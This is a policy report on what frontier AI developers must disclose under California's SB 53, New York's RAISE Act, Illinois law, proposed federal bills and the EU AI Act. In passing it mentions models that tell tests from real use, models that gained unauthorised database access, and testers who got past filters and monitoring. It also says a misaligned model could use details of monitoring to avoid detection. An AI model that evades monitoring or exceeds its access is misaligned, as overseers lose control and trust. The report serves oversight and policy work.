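# What AI developers and governments should have to disclose about AI capabilities and dangers

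## Why outsiders need answers, and what makes a question useful

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the leading edge. The same model can write software, answer questions in law or medicine and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few companies can afford to build one. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the typical cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also counts Meta, xAI and the Chinese firms Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. US state laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A machine that performs a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many. A company that has trained such a model and takes in more than $500 million a year is a "large frontier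 developer" under these laws and has heavier duties.

AI developers know a good deal about their models that customers, legislators and outside scientists do not. Disclosure means sharing some of that knowledge with the public, a government agency, or an outside expert who promises confidentiality. Companies began doing this voluntarily, and laws in several US states and the European Union now require part of it, but people still disagree about which questions companies should have to answer.

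### The basic terms

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The evaluations discussed here mostly test for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. Similarly, a swimming teacher watches a child cross the shallow end before letting her into the deep end.

A danger threshold is a level of capability or risk that a developer says will trigger stronger protection or a halt. Some river towns paint a similar mark on a bridge pier, and people leave when the water reaches it.

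A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a capable model from causing harm. It leaves the capability in place, just as a childproof cap leaves the pills in a bottle unchanged. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and guard the computers that hold the model.

A model report, which companies also call a system card or model card, is a document that a developer issues with a model to describe its tests and risks, much like the leaflet in a box of medicine. The developer describes its standing procedures, including thresholds, in a separate document called the frontier AI framework.

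Catastrophic risk has a legal meaning, and a narrow one. In California's SB 53, which AGORA (2025), an archive of AI laws, reproduces, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

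- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording, and the Illinois law is closely similar, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A chatbot that gives bad medical advice to ten thousand people, one at a time, might do as much damage as a dam bursting above a town and still fall outside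 the definition, because no single incident is large enough.

### What users cannot find out

Anyone with a subscription can put questions to a released model all day. Some facts stay out of reach however long they try.

Outsiders can't tell from using a public model whether it could do serious harm. If a user asks for help with a dangerous pathogen and the model refuses, the user learns only that the safeguards worked. To find out whether the model could have helped, a tester needs a version without the refusal training and filters, and the developer controls that version.

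It is just as hard for outsiders to reconstruct how a model was tested. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding. Training data is also hard to check from outside. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract the text does little to show that it wasn't in the training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that querying a model also cannot show whether the people behind the data gave their consent.

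The public cannot query some models at all. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that developers use for their own research, training data and safety tests. Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely before release and reported a mean fourfold gain in productivity from a preview version. Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to publish it. If a company did not disclose such use, its customers could not detect it.

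Measurements show a wide gap between what AI developers know about their models and what they tell outsiders. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for the effects of the models once in use. Those scores are two years old, but according to *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), many companies still do not share even the size or architecture of their models.

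Developers' own knowledge is incomplete too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review supported by nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes an "evaluation gap" in which test results before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. It is uncomfortable for a company to disclose that it could not rule out a danger, but the disclosure is very informative.

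### Acting early or waiting

Legislators who want to protect people from these dangers have to act on evidence held mostly by the companies, about a technology that changes faster than legislators can study it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Responding too early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. The risks are less hypothetical than they were. The report, from November 2026, notes that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

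Bommasani and colleagues give precedents for both mistakes. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, but the US government didn't require seat belts in all new cars until 1968, and nine years is a long time in AI. Cigarette warnings show how a poor rule can become entrenched. The first federal requirement, in 1966, was a single line on the packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Manufacturers had lobbied for that line over anything stronger, and weak federal regulation then overrode states that wanted to go further.

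Disclosure is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence before anyone has to settle on detailed rules. A legislature can require the publication of test results without deciding which results are acceptable. If the tests measure the wrong thing, it can easily change what it asks for, and if the results get worse, it has a record to act on. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, similarly argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules.

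Bommasani and colleagues named the approach "trust but verify". Government trusts the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Independent parties then check the claims. The oil industry shows why the checking matters. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, energy companies modelled climate change in private, and ExxonMobil's projections of warming proved 63% to 83% accurate. In public the company called such projections uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI developers, many of which have called for transparency themselves. But even without bad motives, claims need checking when a company has a financial stake in the answer and nobody else can see the data.

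Disclosure may not achieve much on its own. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and nutrition labels have not ended obesity. On this view, disclosure disciplines companies only when enforcement and performance standards back it. That seems right if disclosure is meant to replace rules permanently. The objection is weaker if disclosure is a way to learn which rules to write, but even then the answers have to reach someone who can use them.

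### Who gets the answer

An answer can go to the public, a regulator, or a vetted auditor (an independent expert whom the company allows to see confidential material).

Bommasani and colleagues often put public disclosure first because government resources are limited. They observe that the public includes journalists, academics and civil society groups, who are often the first to notice a technology's harms. A regulator can receive information in confidence and act on it. Government testers in Britain and at CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, found ways past non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. An auditor can examine one company in more depth than an agency usually has the staff for. David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal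 monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, as Charnock and colleagues describe. Demand for such people is about to rise because the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

Companies have fair reasons to keep some details from the widest audience. The most familiar is protecting trade secrets. If a developer published how it divides its computing power, rivals might learn of a new training run well before release and speed up their own work. A full account of how a company guards its model would also help someone steal it. Other answers would help people misuse the model. A precise description of a filter shows where the filter is weak, and a list of the weapons questions that a model answered best is close to a guide to using it. Charnock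 and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developer did not intend, should not see how the monitoring works either, because it could use the description to avoid detection.

These reasons usually justify giving less detail or answering later, but seldom justify refusing to answer. A company can publish a ratio where the raw figure would reveal too much, or tell the regulator now and the public after a short delay. Brundage and colleagues propose that selected auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Outsiders would then get a summary or redacted report, while the board, executives and in some cases the regulator would get the full one. But Charnock and colleagues concede that no arrangement fully removes the risk to a company's reputation, which is to be expected.

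### What makes a question useful

A useful question meets five conditions: a company could give a bad answer to it, someone else can check the answer, the answer bears on a decision, it arrives before anyone makes that decision, and people can compare it with other companies' answers.

"Do you take safety seriously?" is not a useful question, because every company will say yes. Answers can also be hard to check. Shen and colleagues find an "enforcement gap" even in US food labelling, where the facts are far simpler than in AI. They also describe a "specification gap", in which a rule requires something other than what its purpose needs. For example, California requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information, but someone who wants to know whether a particular document is included needs a yes or no about that document.

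Mandated disclosures can inform decisions even if, as critics often complain, hardly anybody reads them. Most people do not need to read them if a hospital choosing a system does, or an insurer, or an agency deciding whether to step in. Answers also need to be current. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. Outsiders can compare answers only if companies give them in similar terms, and so far companies do not even make similar commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies on their commitments to share information with governments and peers. Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42 scored 90%, while seven others scored 25% or less.

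"Is your model safe?" meets none of the conditions. It invites a yes, names no test, and leaves each company to choose its own meaning of "safe". Three narrower questions do better:

- With the safeguards off, and with the best prompting, tools and extra training you could give the model, how much further did novices get with it on laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons than novices who had only the internet?
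- What result on that test would have stopped you from releasing the model, and on what date did you write that down?
- When the model changes the systems you use to train its successors, what share of the changes does a human expert review, and by what method?

The answer to the question about novices is a number that could be alarming, and it bears directly on whether to release the model and with which safeguards. The question specifies the best prompting and tools because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Only a regulator or an auditor could repeat the test, since the public has no access to the version without safeguards. Results from different companies can be compared only if the tasks and the novices are similar. Because of the evaluation gap, a low score would still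 be weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

The worst answer a company can give about its stopping point is that it had none, and the next worst is that it set one after the test. A dated internal document shows whether and when the company set one, and the company can show it to an auditor without revealing anything about biology. The company can also make its answer public if it describes the result in general terms.

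The question about human review adapts one from Charnock and colleagues. It concerns how far to let the model work unsupervised inside the company, which the developer decides before any release. An auditor can check the share of work reviewed against the company's logs. But a developer could reach 95% by counting a glance as a review, so the question has to cover how the reviews are done as well as the share.

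## How public demands became disclosure laws in the United States

In 2023 anyone who wanted an AI developer to describe the dangers of its models could only ask. Campaigners did so in public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Answers Now* (2023), a leaflet from a nonprofit that had called that spring for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, lists seven "critical questions" for AI companies. Shortened, they are:

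1. Could the systems you are building destroy civilisation?
2. Do you understand how these systems work?
3. What would make you pause, and how would you do it?
4. Could people use your systems to kill and hurt others, and how will you prevent misuse?
5. Are you responsible for the harms your products cause, and are you liable?
6. Could humanity lose control of advanced AI, and what is your plan for preventing this?
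7. How is AI this powerful compatible with democracy?

Most of these questions are weak requests for information. Company leaders had already answered yes to the first in a May 2023 statement that the leaflet quotes. The statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. An honest answer to the second would have been no for every developer, so the replies could not have shown which company was more careful. A company's reply could not settle the question about liability, because courts and legislatures decide who is liable for a harm. The question about democracy is so open-ended that a company could answer it with an essay instead of specific information.

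The question about pausing is much better because it concerns a decision that a developer may really face, and "we have not decided" is a possible and damaging answer. A written commitment would also give outsiders something to hold the company to. The institute anticipated the obvious loophole and asked how anyone could be sure that a threshold "doesn't simply get moved if it is approached". But the question doesn't specify a capability or a test, so two companies could give sincere answers about quite different dangers. In the questions on misuse and loss of control, the institute first asks whether something "could" happen, which a company can easily concede. It then asks for a plan, which an outsider might be able to check.

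These three questions have counterparts in SB 53, California's frontier AI law of 2025. A large frontier developer must publish how it sets its thresholds. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which partly addresses the worry about moving thresholds. The law does not require a pause when a threshold is crossed. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes both misuse and loss of control. The question about civilisation has a counterpart on a much smaller scale, because the definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The other three questions have no counterpart. A company need not say whether it understands its models or how they fit with democracy, and the fines are for violating the law, not for harm that a model does.

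The leaflet probably did little to shape the law directly. The legislators behind SB 53 worked from a vetoed bill and an expert report, although the institute was one of the bill's registered supporters.

### What companies said when they could refuse

By 2025 the Future of Life Institute had switched to a detailed, mostly multiple-choice questionnaire. It published the answers of OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI side by side, and they give a fair idea of what companies will disclose in a voluntary survey.

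Some answers are informative because they are unflattering. When the institute asked about staff working on technical safety, xAI reported three people on safety engineering and one on product safety. OpenAI said it had "multiple teams" but gave no numbers, and Zhipu declined to answer, calling the matter confidential. The institute also asked whether a written policy required the company to tell any outside authority when tests showed that a model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI and xAI had no such policy, while Zhipu reported one that required it to notify a regulator. When asked whether it had a plan for keeping human-level AI controllable, xAI chose "No, but we're working on it". Zhipu said it had a plan but preferred not to release it because its models had not yet reached that level.

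Other answers show how a tick box can mislead. The institute asked whether each company had released the same version of its model that went through the final round of safety tests, and all three ticked yes. OpenAI then explained that it had tested an earlier version and confirmed its automated results on the final one. That may be a sensible way to work, but someone who saw only the tick would have thought that the released version had gone through the full final round.

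A survey question about extra training produced the reverse problem. Testers sometimes train a model to excel at a dangerous task, such as designing a biological agent, to see how bad the result could be. Zhipu reported doing this in at least three areas of risk, while OpenAI and xAI reported not doing it at all. OpenAI explained that it had tested "helpful-only" versions of its models, which do not refuse requests, and thought this was enough because outsiders cannot obtain the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and retrain them. Zhipu looks the most careful of the three if readers compare only the boxes each company ticked. Its claim may well be true, but the survey provided no way to check it.

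The Foundation Model Transparency Index also suggests that voluntary disclosure has limits. Its overall average reportedly fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Scores for weak areas, such as training data, are lower than the average. The index's questions and the companies it scores can change between editions, so the fall does not prove that each company disclosed less. But it is evidence against the hope that disclosure would keep improving by itself.

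Anthropic wrote in support of California's SB 53 that, without a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Anthropic has an interest in binding its rivals, but the argument is sound, because a firm that publishes an alarming test result gets bad press that a rival can avoid by publishing nothing.

### From the veto to an expert report

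California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. The 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener would have covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's requirements in *SB 53* (September 2025), an analysis for legislators. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the rules. If a model caused death or damage, its developer could have had to pay up to 10% of the computing cost of training it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

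Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where capabilities were heading, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

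Newsom then set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025, and its "trust but verify" approach shifted the debate from what developers may do to what they must disclose. The report favoured publishing information about risks and safeguards, outside evaluation, and incident reports from developers and users. It also suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangers even when no law has been broken. For example, a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be acting illegally.

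The report also advised on which companies to cover, concluding that training compute works best as a simple first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. It cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, since small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential and possibly risky models. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed the advice on compute but ended up with a large revenue threshold despite the caution about company size.

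### What the legislature cut in the summer of 2025

The Senate passed SB 53 as a bill on whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster for AI research. Wiener added disclosure requirements in the Assembly in early July 2025, and they at first became more demanding. Later that month, he accepted further amendments proposed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The most important would require companies to publish their capability thresholds and disclose when a model crossed one. The working group's report had quoted Google's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The committee noted that in both cases readers learned more from the threshold than they could from a description of test procedures, and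 that outside experts could test a model against the same threshold.

By September much of this had gone. The table compares the July text, with the committee's amendments, with the version that became law.

| Question to the developer | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How do you manage catastrophic risk? | An account "in specific detail" | A description of how the developer "approaches" each topic |
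| Has this model crossed a threshold? | An answer in the transparency report, and a report to the Attorney General the first time it happens | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Why did you decide to release it? | The reasoning, the process and the limits of the tests | Dropped |
| Could outsiders reproduce your assessments? | The degree to which they could | Dropped |
| What could outside testers see and say? | Time and extent of access, independence, and any limits on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
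| Can you promptly shut the model down? | Whether the developer has that ability, for models it controls | Dropped |
| What are the risks of using models inside the company? | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Who checks your compliance? | Independent auditors every year from 2030 | Dropped |

The September analysis attributes the narrowing to opponents' concerns. The same round of changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. It also added an exception to the ban on false or misleading statements for those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

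The worst loss is the question about the decision to release. A company would have had to explain its reasoning and admit the weaknesses of its own tests, and if it had released a model because a competitor was about to, that would have been hard to disguise. The question about outside testers mattered for a similar reason. A company's statement that an independent group evaluated the model means little if the group had three days and needed the company's permission to publish, and under the final text a company can leave out both facts.

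The bill did gain a few requirements over the summer. The July version required a developer to write, implement and publish its safety protocol, and the September version also required the developer to comply with it. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold had no duties in July, but by September they had to produce a short report and report incidents. The compliance requirement also has a drawback, because a company that faces a fine for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less.

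### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers a company once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even before release. The revenue test for a large frontier developer combines the company's revenue with that of its affiliates for the previous calendar year. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

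Large frontier developers have to publish a frontier AI framework and review it at least once a year. According to the text of the law in AGORA, it must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and judging whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards in the light of those assessments;
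- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a change to a model is big enough to need a new report;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through its internal governance, that all this happens;
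- managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The transparency report covers a single model and is due by the time the developer deploys it or a substantially changed version. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is evaluation or development. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party involvement and any other steps they took to follow their framework. A model report that contains all this meets the requirement.

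None of the seven basic facts would embarrass a company, and at least one, its website address, is already public. The summaries from large developers can be much more revealing, but the law does not specify which tests a company must run, whether it must turn off the safeguards first, or how long a summary must be. In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The act makes reporting mandatory but lets each company choose its own thresholds and format, so the reports are hard to compare.

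Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Business groups wanted to leave sensitive material out without having to justify it. The required explanation is useful because it at least shows readers where material is missing. The act separately requires companies to report incidents and to send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use.

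### How New York and Illinois changed the model

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act while California's SB 53 was still in committee. The RAISE Act was at first the tougher bill. It required outside audits and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, though it did not require a transparency report for each model. The California committee compared the bills in July 2025 and cited both the RAISE Act and the working group in its plan for audits from 2030. Because of New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the committee also added a 24-hour deadline for emergencies to California's 15-day rule.

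Amendments in March 2026 then brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. The act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, now requires a framework and transparency reports. The amendments removed the audits and lowered the fines but kept the 72-hour deadline. The act also lets the state write detailed rules and requires large developers to keep up-to-date filings on their ownership and business with a state agency.

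Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, combines parts of the California and New York laws. It requires the same two documents, with New York's deadline and filings, and includes whistleblower protections like California's. It is also the first state law to require outside audits, which both other states had dropped.

### One national standard

Companies sell the same model in every state and would prefer a single set of rules. President Trump took up their complaint in November 2025, when he called for one federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Such a standard would involve preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law.

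The three frontier laws create only a mild patchwork. Their definitions nearly match, and a company could write one framework for all three states and work to the shortest deadline. California's law also overrides local rules on frontier models within the state, and lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. The complaint about a patchwork would be stronger if dozens of states each required their own documents, or if one of them defined catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic told the Assembly that it, too, would rather have federal rules, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them.

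Federal attempts to override state AI laws have had little success so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The administration then tried other means, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither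 the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law.

No court has settled that argument. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, which is not a frontier law, but the state replaced it with a weaker act in May 2026 before any court ruled. The suits may have prompted the change, though legislators may also have had other reasons.

Congress could settle the matter with a statute. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of one, the Great American AI Act. It would have brought most of the state requirements into federal law and added licensed outside verifiers. It also dropped the words "single incident" from the definition of catastrophic risk, so it might have covered harm that builds up over many small events. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law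 that specifically regulates the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the three frontier laws most. It warned that the ban could also apply to other laws, such as those on chatbots, if they required changes to how a company trains a model.

Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law.

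On July 23 the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), developed as part of the same broader framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill has three tiers of developer, compared with two in the state laws, and its upper tiers depend on spending as well as revenue.

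| | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | No such tier |
| Great American AI Act draft | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $50 million | Close to the state test | No such tier |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |

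The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes what the bill would require of each tier of developer. Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report covering capabilities and risk assessments, which is more than California requires of its smaller frontier developers. Large developers would also publish a framework, register with a new official in the Commerce Department and undergo yearly audits. An outside body would continuously assess very large developers. The new official would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, whereas SB 53 sets none. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It restores the "single incident" condition that the June draft had left out.

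In return, the bill as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause targets, which suggests that the word "new" doesn't protect existing laws. States would keep their general laws, rules for those who deploy and use AI, protections for minors and control over what they buy.

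If enacted on the day it was introduced, a federal law with these contents would have produced better answers than SB 53, but that might change later. The new official could raise the thresholds for coverage by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. The California committee expected that they would need to be lowered, because as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may take less computing power to build. If that happened, the states could not adopt their own disclosure rules, and Congress would have to act again.

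The sponsors may now drop that part of the bargain. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would make the federal rules a minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. That would address much of Bullock's objection to the June draft. It would also revive the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

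As of early December 2026, the bill is not law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast described it as the leading bill and reported that its sponsors were rewriting it to protect stronger state rules, with Democrats due to take control of the House in January. The current Congress ends that month, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it hasn't passed by then.

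### Cost, company size and compelled speech

Business groups objected to the cost of SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the Assembly that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and called the quarterly summaries of internal risks unnecessary. A grace period for late paperwork is reasonable, and the July version of the bill allowed 30 days for minor, unknowing violations. The wider complaint about cost is weak, because the largest possible fine for one violation is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that the law counts as large. Anthropic also said in its letter that it and many other frontier companies already follow the required practices. Under the law, these companies can use the model reports they already write.

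A related worry is that disclosure rules protect big companies from smaller competitors, because Anthropic can spread the cost of a compliance team over billions of dollars in revenue and a start-up can't. Legislators responded with the tiers, which require smaller frontier developers only to publish seven easy facts and report incidents. The trade groups then objected to this exemption. They cited DeepSeek and the working group's warning about company size, and argued that the law's requirements should depend on the risk of the model.

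They had a point, whatever their motives. Under SB 53, a research company with billions from investors but no product yet could train a model as capable as any in the world without having to publish a risk assessment. The FRONTIER Act would narrow this gap by counting spending, but its large tier would still cover only companies with at least $50 million in revenue. A test based on spending alone would close the gap and still exempt ordinary start-ups, since they don't spend $1 billion on AI development.

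The constitutional objection is harder to assess. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service, within limits. A model's release date clearly qualifies, and a test score probably does too. But a developer could argue that its assessment of whether its product might help kill 50 people is a controversial opinion.

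Two 2024 rulings from the federal appeals court that covers California would help a developer challenging SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that online businesses write reports on the risk of children seeing harmful material. In both cases, the court found that the challengers were likely to win on free speech grounds. The court ruled against the *X Corp.* law even though companies could answer in their own words, so the same defence may not save SB 53.

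California can reply that both of those laws pushed companies to take positions on which lawful speech is harmful, where First Amendment protection is especially strong. SB 53 instead concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and its assessments describe the developer's own product, much like the safety information that governments have long required from makers of drugs and chemicals. This argument seems stronger for test results than for broad judgements about risk. A legislature that wants its disclosure requirements to survive a free speech challenge therefore has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to ask for measurements before opinions. No court is known to have ruled on such a challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law.

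## What the European Union requires, and who sees the answers

Under the American state laws, developers disclose information mostly in public documents, which may be brief and partly redacted. The European Union instead has them report mainly to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, the EU's executive. The office can ask follow-up questions and test a model itself, but it must keep much of what it learns confidential.

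### What the AI Act demands

One chapter of the *EU AI Act* of 2024 covers general-purpose models. Under Article 53, the developer of any such model on the EU market must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes only the training summary as something developers have to publish.

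Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the definition beside the legal text. Systemic risks are specific to highly capable models, can spread widely, and have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The main test is whether training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

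A developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- keep the model secure against attackers.

The European definition of risk is much wider than the American one. It has no minimum number of deaths and no "single incident" condition, so harm spread over many users could count. The Commission's examples include manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Coverage also doesn't depend on revenue, so a well-funded company with no sales would have the full European duties once it put a model on the market. Before that point the AI Act is weaker than California's law, which covers a developer from the start of training.

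### The framework

Lawyers could argue for years over what "state of the art" means, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that specifies documents developers can produce to meet their duties. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the safety and security part, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

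A company that signs must write a framework, as in California, but the code is more exact about the contents. The framework has to include:

- the points during a model's life, such as an amount of training compute, at which the company will run quick extra tests, with reasons for choosing them;
- the criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable, including a series of risk tiers, with a justification;
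- the safeguards the company would need at each tier;
- an estimate of when it expects to have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to develop, release or use a model, and how;
- who in the company is responsible for what;
- how it will update the framework.

The estimate is the most unusual item, and California's law has no equivalent. A company might have to write that it sees a 60% chance of reaching its next risk tier for cyberattacks within a year, and explain its assumptions. Few companies would publish that willingly, since rivals could read it as a product plan. A regulator could use it to prepare and later check how accurate the company's forecasts were. The code lets companies give a range and draw on estimates made jointly with other developers, so a cautious company could still submit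 a vague estimate.

The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If the company used all the time allowed, the office would have about a week with the framework before release. The office could notice a missing chapter in that time, but it probably couldn't challenge a risk tier.

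Every update needs a changelog with the reasons for each change. The company must also review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Those grounds include a near miss, even one involving another developer's similar model. The review has to record every time the company failed to follow the framework, and why. Asking about these failures is excellent by the standards set out earlier, because an honest answer may be embarrassing and internal records can confirm it.

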